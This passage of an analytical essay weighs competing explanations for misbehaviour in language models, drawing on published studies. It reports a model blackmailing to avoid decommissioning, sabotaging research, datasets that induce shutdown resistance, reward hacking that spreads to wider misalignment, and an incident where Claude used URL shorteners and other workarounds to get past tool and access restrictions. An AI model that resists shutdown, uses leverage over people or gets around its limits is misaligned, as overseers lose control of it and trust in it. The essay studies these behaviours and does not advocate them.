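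The rewards encouraged the same cheating in both cases, so they can't fully explain the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from pretraining that reward hacking goes with other kinds of misalignment, and that calling it acceptable breaks this association. The model could have learned the association from text about AI, as the imitation hypothesis predicts, or from text about people, because someone who cheats in one part of a story is often dishonest in the rest of it.

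### How strong is Anthropic's case about blackmail?

Anthropic's public statement about "evil" AI is more confident than the research behind it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for the blackmail: safety training encouraged it by mistake, other training encouraged it, or safety training didn't cover such situations and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They conclude that the fallback was largely responsible, and say that the model "most likely" learned how AI systems behave from science fiction.

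In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often if the prompt called the AI something other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude. It doesn't show whether the misbehaviour came from stories about AI, stories about people or the model's reasoning about the scenario.

The team also trained models on fourteen million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced misbehaviour even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a larger test, training on a mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's *constitution* (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

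These results show that text about AI can change the behaviour, but not what caused it in the first place. Anthropic also trained the model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which users face ethical dilemmas and the model advises them. This worked as well as a much larger set of examples in which the AI itself resists temptation, but it doesn't follow that a lack of advice conversations caused the blackmail.

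Kutasov and colleagues rule out the two explanations based on faulty training partly because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning. But they used only tasks that target harmlessness, which they chose as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, likewise describes a scaled-down run that focused on alignment data. Neither run tests whether reinforcement learning on programming or other practical tasks had made the models more ruthless in pursuing goals.

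The models' own explanations fit the prompt hypothesis at least as well. In one version of the test, the prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests. In a typical response, the model wrote that being decommissioned would prevent it from serving those interests, so it should use the affair as leverage. This reasoning follows in a few steps from a goal and a threat that the prompt supplied. This isn't proof, because a model's stated reasoning may not be what determined its action, and AIs in fiction often reason this way, so the model may have imitated the reasoning too.

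Changes to the scenario also had a large effect. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study in which giving models an independent channel for raising concerns reduced blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models. The models' training text did not change, so their use of blackmail depended heavily on what else they could do. The same paper notes that models blackmailed more often when their reasoning treated the scenario as real. This seems to count against Kutasov and colleagues' suggestion that Claude saw the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, though a character in a story would also treat its events as real.

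Models may also learn misbehaviour from text about people, and this explanation is the hardest to separate from imitation of stories about AI. AI Futures Project notes that there are thousands of stories about good and bad AI systems but millions about good and bad people, and argues that one more story about AI has very little weight. That argument is convincing for a single story, but all the stories about AI together could still matter, as with the 200 documents about Marie Curie. The comparison with people is a stronger objection. Even Anthropic designed some of its stories to show good mental health, because it held that human psychology heavily informs what a model knows about characters. A direct test would remove stories about AI from one model's training data and stories about human blackmail from another's.

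### Training data that doesn't depict the behaviour

Training data can cause a behaviour without resembling it or an obvious reward for it, a case that none of the four explanations covers. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for ordinary-looking fine-tuning data that causes an unexpected behaviour. The search produced 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. One of their methods removes any answer that mentions or hints at the behaviour.

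In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who examined a sample of the datasets correctly predicted a behaviour that each one caused, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86% of trials. Fine-tuning on many of these datasets makes a model more likely to resist shutdown, although searching them for depictions of shutdown resistance would probably find nothing.

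Ye and colleagues searched for these datasets on purpose, so the results don't show how often such effects happen by accident. The standard for success was also fairly low, because a dataset only had to raise the behaviour clearly above its usual rate and produce at least three examples of it. But they also cite an accidental case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 became more dishonest because of data for teaching business skills, which a search for stories about dishonest AI would not have found.

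### Explaining an incident in a closed model

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took that nobody had asked for. In some cases, Claude used URL shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

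Each explanation could account for the URL shorteners. Claude may have learned the trick from web forums, where people explain this sort of thing to each other. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded Claude for completing tasks despite obstacles. Claude may also have worked out the trick from the tool's error messages, or learned from fiction that AI systems get around their restrictions. Fiction seems to me the least likely explanation for something so mundane, but outsiders can't test that judgement because they can't search Claude's training data.

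The experiments on open and small models show that text about AI can shift how a model behaves, by an amount that depends on the claims in the text, when the model trains on it and what training follows. We can't infer from them how much of that text Claude trained on, or whether its effect persisted through Claude's much more extensive post-training.

Anthropic could investigate further because it has the data and presumably the saved checkpoints. It could run the same task on versions of Claude from before and after reinforcement learning to see when the behaviour appeared. If an early version already used the trick, it would make sense to search the pretraining text for it, in advice written for people as well as in stories about AI.
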